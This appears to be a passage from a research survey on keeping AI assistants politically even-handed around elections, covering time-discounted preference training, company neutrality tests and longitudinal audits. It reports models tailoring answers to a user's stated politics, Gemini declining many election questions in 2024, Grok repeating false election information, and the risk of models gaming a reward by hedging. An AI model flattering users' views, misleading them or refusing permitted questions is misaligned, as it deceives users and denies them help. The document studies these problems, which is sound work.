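total loss = Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × [ −log σ(h) ]

T is the present time step and t is the step when someone made the comparison. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest step have a weight of 1, and each step further back multiplies the weight by γ. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. If γ is 1, the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

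Son and colleagues tested this on simulated changes of opinion. In one test, the preferences in the data shifted over 100 time steps from typical American answers on global issues to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO then predicted the latest preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. In tests with a sudden change, the gap reached 20 percentage points when the change came late and affected most comparisons. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well.

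*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adopts the idea by applying time weights to the successive turns of a conversation, and *Controllable AI* (2026) cites NS-DPO as a remedy for outdated preference data.

### When newer preferences are a poor guide

NS-DPO treats newer preferences as truer because its stated aim is to match what people prefer at the present step, so older comparisons are useful only as evidence about the present. In every simulated change, the new preferences lasted until the final test, so the older data really were out of date.

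A temporary change in preferences breaks that pattern. Raters might judge answers about the fairness of a count differently in the weeks around an election, then return to their earlier views by spring. A developer who runs NS-DPO in late November would get a model that accurately reflects November's preferences, but people would still be using it in April, after those preferences had changed back. Son and colleagues recognise that a fixed model gives later users answers based on earlier preferences, but they did not test a change that later reversed.

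Their theory would make this problem worse. It recommends setting the discount factor as follows:

γ = 1 − √( B / (d × T) )

B is the total distance that preferences move over the whole period, d is the number of features that describe an answer, and T is the number of time steps. A temporary shift adds to B twice, once in each direction, even though preferences end up where they began. The formula then gives a lower γ, which puts even more weight on recent data. This helps if several months of ordinary ratings have followed the shift, but does harm if the data end in the middle of it.

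Developers also can't assume that every sudden change is temporary. The Selma marchers' demand in 1965 became a lasting norm, and a model trained to ignore abrupt changes would have been slow to learn it. Ratings alone won't show whether a change is temporary or lasting. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some questions in sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult.

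Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving later choices more weight when people have legitimately changed their minds, and using methods that tolerate noise when the inconsistency is random. After an election, partisan raters may also change their answers because their candidate has just won or lost. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes more generally that people usually rate an answer on the spot, and may judge it differently once they have seen its consequences.

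### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 104 weeks of ratings, and the last eight weeks are the event window around an election. If every week supplies the same number of ratings and all ratings count equally, ratings from the window carry 8/104, or 7.7%, of the total weight.

Now suppose the developer applies NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 per week. The window's share becomes:

(1 − 0.95⁸) / (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁴) = 0.337 / 0.995 ≈ 34%

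Elections also bring more activity. If each week in the window supplies three times the usual number of ratings, the window contains the equivalent of 24 ordinary weeks of ratings out of 120, or 20%, before discounting. With discounting, its share rises to about 60%.

| | All ratings count equally | γ = 0.95 per week |
|---|---|---|
| Same volume every week | 7.7% | 34% |
| Triple volume in the last eight weeks | 20% | 60% |

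Most of what the model learns from these ratings would then come from eight weeks out of two years. This result depends heavily on how long a time step is. Son and colleagues used 0.95 with abstract steps that could stand for days or years. If the developer applied 0.95 per month instead, those eight weeks would hold about 13% of the weight at the normal volume of ratings and 30% at triple the volume.

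A model's opinions may not follow these shares of weight in proportion. If raters in the window mostly agree with each other and disagree with earlier raters, their view could have more influence than its 60% share implies, because of the exaggeration that Liu and colleagues found.

### Reducing the weight of the event window

The next table applies several remedies to the case with triple volume. Unless a row says otherwise, γ stays at 0.95 per week.

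| Remedy | Window's share of the weight | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Tested only on simulated changes that lasted |
| Cap each week at its usual volume | 34% | Inference |
| Cap the whole window at 8/104 of the weight | 7.7% | Inference |
| Wait six months before using the window's ratings | 23% | Inference |
| Wait a year | 7% | Inference |
| Centre the weights on a week one year earlier | 5% | Son and colleagues suggest this kind of weighting but haven't tested it |
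| Replay, with half the update from older data | 50% | Tested on web text, not on political norms |
| Replay, with an equal share for every eight-week period | 7.7% | Tested on web text, not on political norms |
| Separate weights for facts and norms | 60% for facts, 7.7% for norms | Inference |

A weekly cap removes the extra volume but not the discount, so the window's share of the total weight is still more than four times its share of the calendar. Capping the whole window at its calendar share, 7.7%, would mean cutting each of its ratings to about one-eighteenth of the weight it would otherwise have. Neither cap changes who does the rating. If unusually partisan users supplied most of the extra ratings, a random third of those ratings would be just as partisan.

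Waiting works because other ratings accumulate while the window's own ratings age. The figures are based on volume returning to normal straight after the window. Waiting also lets the developer show the same raters the same answers again in spring. Judgements that have reversed probably reflected the spike, although the kidney study suggests that some would have changed anyway. But waiting delays useful corrections too, including complaints that the assistant gave an out-of-date list of candidates.

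A developer who can identify an earlier period of ordinary politics could give the most weight to ratings from a date in that period and less to ratings from before or after it. But the model would then take longer to learn about a lasting change in norms.

For replay, the table treats the window as the newest of thirteen eight-week periods. The developer fixes each period's share of the update, so neither the triple volume nor γ affects the result. Half replay is the better-supported choice for general knowledge, since in TiC-LM it kept most older material while losing little on the newest month. But half of the update still comes from the election period, which seems too much for judgements about whether losing candidates should concede.

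A developer could weight ratings about facts separately from ratings about norms. A rating that prefers the answer with the correct winner should count for more when it is recent, because the facts have changed. Recency is no reason to give more weight to a rating that prefers one view of concession, so the developer could stop discounting older ratings about norms and cap the share that comes from the period around an election. TiC-LM gives some indirect support for separate weights, because the best amount of replay (older data mixed back into training) differed between subjects that change quickly and subjects that don't.

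A single rating often covers both accuracy and conduct. Suppose an answer gives the correct vote count and also urges the loser to concede, and a rater prefers it to one with an old count and no advice. The developer can't tell which difference led to the rater's choice. Asking raters to judge accuracy and conduct separately would produce two records with different weights, but it would take more of their time. Developers would also need to check that raters can keep the two judgements apart when their own candidate has just lost.

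## How developers define and test political neutrality at election time

AI companies publish little about how they weight ratings, but more about how they want their assistants to handle politics. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described in detail how they test this behavior.

### What the companies aim for

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviour the company wants from Claude. It should avoid volunteering political opinions, use neutral terms where it can, and stay accurate on every topic. Where people disagree about the evidence or the morality of an issue, it should present several views. If a user asks for the best case for a position, Claude should give one that people who hold that position would recognise as their own view. Anthropic trains for this by rewarding answers that fit written character traits, then repeats the main instructions in the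 system prompt. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these standards.

OpenAI says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an assistant that is objective by default but leaves users in control, so they can still ask for a one-sided essay. Users can also change the assistant's tone in the settings, but OpenAI says this doesn't change the facts the assistant gives.

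Google has published less on this. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) promises reliable information and rules against misleading voters that apply equally to every party, but doesn't discuss bias in the answers of Google's own AI products. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted to remove bias and have the model explain both sides of contentious issues. According to Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Meta's statement on the 2026 elections did not cover its AI assistant, and xAI had no clear election policy.

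The system prompt for xAI's assistant, Grok, is the best guide to the company's aims. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, as Fortune (2025) reported. xAI then changed the prompt twice more within about a week. Grok's answer on the number of genders went from "potentially infinite" on 8 July to only two by 11 July, according to The Decoder. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions. A company can therefore change an assistant's politics during a campaign without retraining the model.

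American developers also have a commercial reason to show that they are neutral. President Trump's July 2025 executive order on ideological neutrality bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*). The order named diversity, equity and inclusion programmes as a threat to reliable AI. It covers only what the government buys, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two. Anthropic published its test four months after the order, while the White House's AI adviser was accusing the company of promoting liberal views. The order can't be the only reason for Anthropic's work on neutrality, because the company had been training Claude to be even-handed since early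 2024.

### Changes for the 2026 elections

For the 2026 elections, the companies concentrated on voting information and results. Anthropic showed a banner when users asked Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots. In the United States, the banner linked to TurboVote, a service run by the non-profit Democracy Works. Claude relied on web search for recent news, such as who was running. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests with more than 600 questions about the midterms, the Claude models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. These figures don't measure how often the models answered correctly.

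Anthropic also tested the two models on 300 harmful election requests, such as writing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as drafting campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations with someone running a covert influence campaign, their scores were 94% and 90%, respectively.

By 20 October, OpenAI had added Democracy Works' data on deadlines and voting locations to ChatGPT's answers, and it arranged for live vote counts from the Associated Press to appear there after the polls closed (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). It banned political advertising on ChatGPT and the use of its products to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. Campaigns could still use its products for translation, planning and everyday writing.

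In 2024, Google's Gemini assistant declined many election questions, and Google applied similar limits to the AI summaries in its search results. Bernard found that by June 2026, Gemini and the conversational version of Google search were answering election questions, while ordinary search still left out the AI summary. From about 2 February, States United had seen Google's AI search replace written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions than for others. According to Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), Google began adding official voting information to its AI search products in September, with the Gemini app to follow.

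Meta describes notices about voting at the top of Facebook and Instagram feeds, which would not affect its assistant's answers. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI added a link to an official voting site in 2024, after five state officials complained that Grok had repeated false election information for ten days.

Most of these measures concern facts and procedures. A live vote count can correct an assistant that names the wrong winner, but it doesn't settle how the assistant should discuss whether the loser should concede. In their election statements, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't disclose how they treat data from the election period in training, including whether they filter news and posts or give less weight to users' conversations and ratings. Meta and xAI don't appear to have published anything on this either. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any developer caps or delays its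 use of ratings from those weeks, and can only test how the finished assistants behave.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test measures even-handedness. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description, makes it possible to follow the procedure step by step:

1. Anthropic chose 150 topics in American politics and wrote down two opposing positions on each.
2. It put both positions into the same kind of request, such as a persuasive essay, a funny story or a summary of supporting research. Nine kinds of request for each of 150 topics make 1,350 pairs.
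3. The model answers the two requests in a pair separately.
4. A second model, the grader, reads both answers and chooses one of three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful.
5. Anthropic records the probability that the grader gives to "similarly helpful". The pair counts as even-handed if this is above 0.5.
6. The final score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

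For example, a pair with a probability of 0.7 passes and one with 0.4 fails. A pair at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99, so the score doesn't measure how much the answers differ. Anthropic separately measures how often the model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing arguments.

In a comparison Anthropic published in November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The order of the top four means little, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it had found that system prompts can noticeably change the results. Opus 4.1 mentioned the other side's arguments most often, in 46% of its answers, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 35%, Grok 4 at 34% and Llama 4 at 31%. Llama 4 had the highest refusal rate, at 9%.

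Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, so Anthropic checked whether other models would give similar marks. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of a sample of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But most pairs pass, so two graders would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.55. They differed most over Llama 4's answers. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was neutral and pleasant but didn't do what the user asked.

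In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. These are too close to the previous year's scores to show improvement, since scores vary somewhat between runs. Anthropic tests models before it releases them, so the scores don't track what happens during a campaign.

The test gives every topic equal weight, which could hide a problem at election time. Suppose a model passes 96% of pairs on 145 topics but only 50% on five topics about a disputed election. Its overall score would be 94.5%. If half of the political questions people asked in a given week were about those five topics, weighting the score by the questions asked would lower it to 73%. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their current importance to the public.

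### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI checks each answer for bias on its own rather than comparing answers in pairs. It chose 100 topics from party platforms and cultural debates and wrote five questions on each, about 500 in all. Each set has one neutral question, one mildly liberal, one mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question begins with the claim that the country is "being invaded", while the charged liberal question refers to "racist border militarization".

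OpenAI then wrote example answers it considered objective and used them to refine the grader's instructions. The grader, a version of GPT-5, checks each answer for five kinds of bias. The table gives an invented example of each in reply to a voter who writes, "They stole this election from us. Why hasn't he refused to concede?"

| Kind of bias | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view, beyond correcting facts | "People who believe these theories rarely look at evidence." |
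| Escalating the user's language | "You should be furious at this attack on your country." |
| Expressing a political opinion as its own | "I think your candidate deserved to win." |
| Covering one side only | A list of reasons to hold out, with none for conceding |
| Refusing without a good reason | "I can't discuss elections." |

The grader combines its findings into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Among OpenAI's older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI's own reference answers didn't reach zero because the marking is strict. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal ones. When they showed bias, they most often expressed opinions, covered only one side or escalated the user's language. They rarely refused to answer.

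OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of bias. But most answers have nothing to do with politics. If 3.9% were political, as in Zu's data, then fewer than about one in 390 political answers showed signs of bias. That rate is still low, but it could rise during an election without any change in the model, because people would send more charged questions.

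OpenAI left web search out of the test, which is the test's biggest gap for election use. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT will describe a disputed vote count when it draws on that evening's news.

### How one model can score 95% and 52%

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 95% for Opus 4.7 on its own test. A month later, in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported that the same model averaged 51.8% on their measures. The model scored 90% when they ran Anthropic's test, so most of the gap must come from differences between the tests.

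Anthropic pairs requests for opposing positions on one topic, such as an essay for gun control and an essay against it. Phan and colleagues make the same request about two subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when they asked it to criticise Christianity, but when they asked the same about Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

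Their average combines two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model checks both answers together for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as choosing unrepresentative examples to make one side look bad, then rates the pair as showing no, slight or frequent bias. Opus 4.7 scored 39.3%. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful, and Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%.

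Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency doesn't directly measure consistency. A model that gave everyone the same partly helpful answer would lose marks, while Anthropic's grader would probably pass it for treating both sides alike. The sentiment score is also more sensitive to small differences than Anthropic's grader. Suppose a model writes 100 pairs of equally thorough answers but always adds one extra caveat for the same side. Anthropic's grader could pass every pair as similarly helpful, but the sentiment score would be 50% if a judge gave half marks for slight bias.

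The stricter test can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single answer, but it can also flag real differences as bias. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so accurate criticism of them will differ. Two candidates who dispute a result may have very different evidence. For election questions, a safer test keeps the facts identical and swaps only the party labels.

### Training a model to be consistent

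Phan and colleagues also used these ideas to train a model, Qwen3-14B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. About 500 prompts rewarded direct and substantial help. Another 500 or so used a combined reward:

reward = balance × helpfulness

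To score balance, the researchers had another model write a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer on each topic. An answer scored highest when the judge placed it midway between the two. Multiplying this score by the helpfulness score means that an empty answer earns nothing, however balanced it is. The model could otherwise earn rewards by hedging everything or, if scored only on helpfulness, by adopting whatever view the prompt invited.

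Training raised Qwen's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The average of those two scores, 78.3%, was higher than that of any leading model the researchers tested. Grok 4.1 Fast was the best of those, at 67.5%. The researchers used different judge models for training and testing, but both judges worked from the same list of rhetorical techniques, so some of the gain may come from learning this particular idea of bias. That doesn't explain the whole gain, because Qwen's score on Anthropic's test, which uses quite different prompts, also rose from 82% to 98%.

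Instructions alone did much less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, the sentiment score rose, but the helpfulness score fell by about the same amount.

The sample answers determine the midpoint the model learns. If the right-leaning samples are mild and the left-leaning ones extreme, that midpoint will lean left. A midpoint is also the wrong target for a factual question, such as whether officials destroyed ballots. A developer using this training for elections would need to keep such questions out of the balance prompts and reward accuracy on them instead.

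### Principles, ballots and readers

Even when researchers agree on what counts as left and right, a model's position can depend on the kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that helps voters compare candidates. Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament and found that the models generally agreed most with the left. He then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 national referenda from 2021 to 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. One refused almost every vote in the main test, and the other eight mostly sided with the centre.

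On the questionnaire, the models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but on the referenda it was 22 points lower. A model's position on the questionnaire also didn't predict how it would vote in the referenda.

Barmettler favors the explanation that models may endorse progressive principles but answer more cautiously when a specific law has drawbacks. Left-wing parties recommended a yes vote more often, so a model that tends to reject change would agree with them less. Grok answered yes to only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral to eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. The evidence is limited because the second test covered only eight models and replaced a four-point scale with a yes-or-no choice. Changing the scale probably lowered agreement overall but shouldn't have changed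 which parties the models agreed with most.

A model could favour existing law when answering questions about American ballot measures and still score zero on a left–right scale. In Alaska, for example, such a model would have advised against adopting ranked-choice voting in 2020 and against repealing it in 2026.

Another approach is to ask people on each side what they think of the answers. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, with prompts based on real Reddit posts. They ruled out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Among the rest, they looked for the answer with the most equal approval from both sides, a standard they call maximum equal approval. A refusal could treat both sides alike and still fail this test because neither side finds it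 useful.

Liberals mostly approved of the models' default answers more than conservatives did. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's average approval was 0.72 from the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 and 0.64, and Grok 4.1 scored 0.61 and 0.60. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to write one short paragraph for each side, approval was almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.68. Answers that argued only for a person's own side scored less than 0.1 higher. Charged questions led to lower approval, which fits OpenAI's finding.

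These results are compatible with high scores on Anthropic's test, because a model may write equally good essays for both sides on request but answer an open question in a way that liberals prefer. Stray and colleagues criticise company tests for not using human judgements and for being proprietary and opaque. The second criticism does not apply to every company, since Anthropic has published its questions and its grader's instructions.

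Approval would be a poor test of answers about whether an election was fair. Republicans' trust in the 2024 result jumped after Trump won, so an answer could gain or lose their approval within days even if neither its wording nor the evidence about the count changed. Stray and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than disputes about facts.

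Automated judges can also disagree about identical answers. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) adapted Anthropic's method to 11 models and 16 languages and had three judges grade the same pairs. The overall share of pairs graded even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the judge. That 11-point gap is wider than the one between first and fifth place in Anthropic's comparison. The judges agreed on where the problems were, and the main judge passed only 60% to 75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change.

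The same study measured where each model's neutral writing fell between its own arguments for and against a policy. The wording of the request accounted for 88% of the variation. Of the rest, the language of the prompt accounted for about five times as much as the choice of model. The results of a test that words each question in only one way, and only in English, may therefore depend more on the question than on the assistant.

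### Who seems to be asking

A model's answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models questions from American opinion surveys and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They then repeated the 500 questions that most divided the parties, sometimes adding a sentence in which the user claimed a political identity.

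| Who asks | Share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By a finer measure of distance, the conservative identity moved answers about eight times as far as the progressive one. One reason is that the models already leaned left, so they had less room to move further that way. Another may be that they answered the plain question as if a progressive had asked it. When the researchers asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted, the models chose the typical Democratic answer 75% of the time. These replies may not show what produced the original answers, but they are consistent with the other results.

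OpenAI found that charged liberal questions affected its models more than conservative ones. This finding and Törnberg and Schimmel's can both be true, because OpenAI measured distance from objectivity, while Törnberg and Schimmel measured movement. Suppose a model starts slightly left, at −0.4, where 0 is the centre. If a conservative user moves it to +0.4, it has shifted by 0.8 but is no further from the centre. If a liberal user moves it to −0.6, it has shifted by only 0.2 but is now less neutral. Differences between the models and prompts could also explain some of the contrast.

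Ordinary users may see smaller shifts than these, because the researchers stated the user's politics outright and made the models choose from a list of answers. The shift was slight in the Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory, which used real accounts. Still, a test that sends only anonymous questions could miss an assistant that gives Republicans and Democrats different answers about a disputed vote count.

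### A test built around an election

None of the company tests follows an assistant through an election. Such a test would require asking questions before, during and after the event, and comparing election topics with control topics that the event should affect less. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models analyse international conflicts, similarly compared each model's bias score on the main pairs of scenarios with its score on control pairs. Two Qwen models had the largest gaps, and their control scores were similar to other models', which suggests that they were more sensitive to the countries involved.

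The researchers would write a fixed set of questions well before an election and repeat it unchanged. The set would include questions about counting rules and concession, each with a second version that swaps the party labels. Because wording has a large effect on the answers, they would phrase every question in many ways. They would also ask each one anonymously, as a Democrat, and as a Republican.

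Fixed questions can't cover events that nobody foresaw, such as a second candidate with the same name. The researchers would therefore add new questions each week, based on the news. These would have no earlier scores for comparison, so they would mainly show whether the fixed set was missing something. Keeping some of the fixed questions secret would stop developers from training on them.

The next table uses invented numbers on the Princeton project's slant scale, where positive scores favour the Republican side.

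| | Two months before | Election week | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average slant on election questions | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average slant on control questions | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Between the first test and election week, slant rises by 0.15 on the election questions and by 0.10 on the controls. The part specific to the event is the difference:

event-specific change = 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05

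Without the controls, a researcher would attribute the whole 0.15 change to the election, even though 0.10 of it might come from a model update that affected all political topics. Two months later, both sets are 0.10 above where they started, so the event-specific change has disappeared but the general one remains.

A change of 0.05 is small and would take many answers to detect. If each of the four averages in the calculation comes from n independent answers, and single answers typically vary by σ, the standard error of the result is:

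standard error = 2σ / √n

With a standard deviation of 0.8 and 400 answers per average, the standard error is 0.08, which is larger than the effect of 0.05. With 6,400 answers per average, it falls to 0.02, which is enough to distinguish the effect from zero. Repeating the same questions would reduce the number of answers needed, because differences between questions would cancel out.

Choosing control questions is harder than doing the arithmetic because the election may affect the answers to those questions too. Campaigns argue about taxes, for example, so partisan pages may fill the search results for a tax question that seems unrelated to a disputed vote count. Subtracting any slant the election adds to the controls would hide part of its effect. Researchers could add a second group of control questions about political disputes in a country with no election that season.

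Researchers should run every question with web search on and off. If slant rises only when search is on, the likely cause is the pages the assistant reads. If it rises either way, the developer has probably changed the model or its system prompt. Researchers would also need to record refusals separately. In 22.3% of the main pairs in *Poli-Bias*, one of the Qwen models rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. Leaving out these cases greatly reduced the model's bias score.

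The grading has to stay the same throughout, or a change of grader could look like a change in the assistant. Researchers could save all the answers, remove the dates, and have the same judge models and the same people from both parties grade them in random order after the event. The human raters may still be angry or pleased about the result, but their mood would affect answers from September and November alike. The graders should also score facts, norms and tone separately.

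The fixed questions would become useful again when the developer releases a model trained on text from the election. If the new model were more suspicious of close counts than the old one, the developer would have reason to examine what it had learned from the campaign. The developer could then retrain a copy without the event-window data to find out whether those data were the cause.

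## What repeated audits show about assistants over time

To learn what an assistant would have said about a candidate in October, someone has to ask it in October and save the answer. Metaxa and Engler give this as a main reason for monitoring assistants continuously. Many answers, such as the AI summaries above search results, disappear when the user closes the page. A few research groups have repeatedly asked assistants the same questions over weeks or months. They found that assistants can change during a campaign, sometimes overnight, but they could seldom establish why.

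### Twelve models in the 2024 campaign

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) queried twelve models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024, a week after the presidential election. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" at the start or a request for a concise answer at the end. Another 32 questions, from tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, brought the total to 12,638 prompts. The project collected over 16 million answers, according to *Peering inside political AI*, an article from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

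Eight of the models had no internet access. A ninth, from the search company Perplexity, had search built in, and the researchers made three more by connecting GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro to Google. Newer models have since surpassed all twelve, so the study is now most useful for its method.

The researchers sorted the questions by whether the campaign should affect the answers. They called 158 endogenous, meaning the answers should stay the same unless the model itself changes. One is about how Americans debated health care before 2024. The other 415 were exogenous, meaning a good answer might change with events, such as the answer to a question about a candidate's controversies. The endogenous questions serve as controls that help separate changes in the model from the effects of the news.

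To compare answers as different as a date and a paragraph on health care, Cen and colleagues used a small language model to turn each answer into an embedding. This is a list of numbers, 384 in this case, that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. For each model and question, they averaged the embeddings from all the days and measured how far each day's answer was from that average:

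distance = 1 − (u · a) / (|u| × |a|)

Here u is the day's embedding and a is the average. Each is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in space. The term u · a is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and |u| and |a| are the lengths of the arrows. The formula gives the cosine distance, which is 0 if the arrows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The measure can show that answers have changed, but not how. "The loser should concede" and "the loser should not concede" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings, while a harmless rewording could register as a larger change. Because the measure compares each day with the average, it can also miss a lasting change. If a model switched answers halfway through the study, both answers would be about equally far from the average, and the graph would stay nearly flat.

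### Three sudden changes and one explanation

Among the models without internet access, Cen and colleagues found three sudden, lasting changes. They could explain only the one on 2 October, which appeared in GPT-4o alone. Around that day OpenAI replaced the May version of the model with an August version under the same name.

The step on 3 September appeared in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini. It was clear in answers about predictions and exit polls, but not in answers about how elections work. The researchers found no known update that explained either this step or the one on 24 September.

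The changes in wording were mild. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about how men and women would vote by stating that Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee. Afterwards it more often stated that nobody had confirmed Harris and Trump as nominees. Harris had been the nominee since early August, so both answers were out of date. On 23 September it described its forecast for Harris as "a net unfavorable rating", and a day later as "the challenges she faces in public perception". The later wording is a little kinder to Harris, but it is one example from thousands of answers.

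New training is an unlikely explanation for the changes in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the researchers had requested a fixed version dated 20 June. It would also be a strange coincidence if Anthropic and OpenAI had both changed their models on 3 September. Something may have changed in the researchers' own system for sending questions, though Cen and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. They switched to a different Perplexity model on the same date, so they were evidently editing the system at about that time. There is no direct evidence that a change to the system caused the step, but it would explain why models from rival companies changed together.

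The answers also varied from day to day for no apparent reason, even though the researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. At that setting, a model without internet access should in principle give the same answer every time. Gemini 1.0 Pro varied most. Asked about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances, it discussed his son's business dealings on one date and classified documents, his age and inflation on a later one. Neither answer reflected anything that had just happened. Someone who had saved only those two answers, one from before a debate or scandal and one from after, could easily have concluded that the event caused the difference.

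Search made answers vary more, and not all of that variation came from the news. Until mid-September, Gemini with search reported that voters trusted Harris more than Trump on the economy. Over the next few days it alternated between that answer and one describing voters as split, which could reflect new polls or different search results. GPT-4o with search changed abruptly around 11 October because more of its answers were being cut off at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, a limit the researchers had set to save money. The same limit made Claude with search look unusually stable, because many of its answers were cut off before they got past restating the question.

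Even on a single day, a model's implied prediction for the election could depend on which question the researchers asked. Many models refused to predict a winner, so Cen and colleagues inferred predictions from their answers to exit-poll questions. They asked each model how all voters would answer a question and how each candidate's voters would, then calculated which mix of supporters would produce the figure for all voters. If a model's answers were that 80% of Harris voters, 40% of Trump voters and 60% of all voters would be optimistic, they implied a tie. GPT-4o's answers tended to imply more Harris voters on questions about issues such as climate change, and more Trump voters on questions about how well the federal government was working. An audit that changed its questions during the campaign could therefore record a shift in a model's predictions that came only from the new questions.

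### Candidate traits and Harris's nomination

Harris became the Democratic nominee on 5 August 2024, two weeks after Biden left the race. Cen and colleagues asked assistants which candidate fit each of 27 descriptions, such as "the most trustworthy" or "the most divisive". GPT-4o mini scored how strongly each answer pointed to Trump, Harris, Biden, someone else or no one. The researchers then dropped the scores for "someone else" and "no one" and rescaled the three candidates' scores to add up to 100.

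After the nomination, Biden's share fell for every trait except "incompetent". Harris gained nearly all of what he lost on "charismatic", "compassionate", "likable" and "popular". Trump gained most of what he lost on "competent", "decisive", "qualified" and "trustworthy", even though Harris was Biden's vice-president. Harris's share rose markedly for "honest" and fell for "ethical" and "qualified".

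Cen and colleagues say this is not a causal analysis, because they couldn't control for everything else that changed. The period before the nomination lasted two weeks, while the one after it lasted fourteen and included all three step changes and the election. Eight of the eleven systems in the comparison had no internet access, so they had no way to get news of the nomination.

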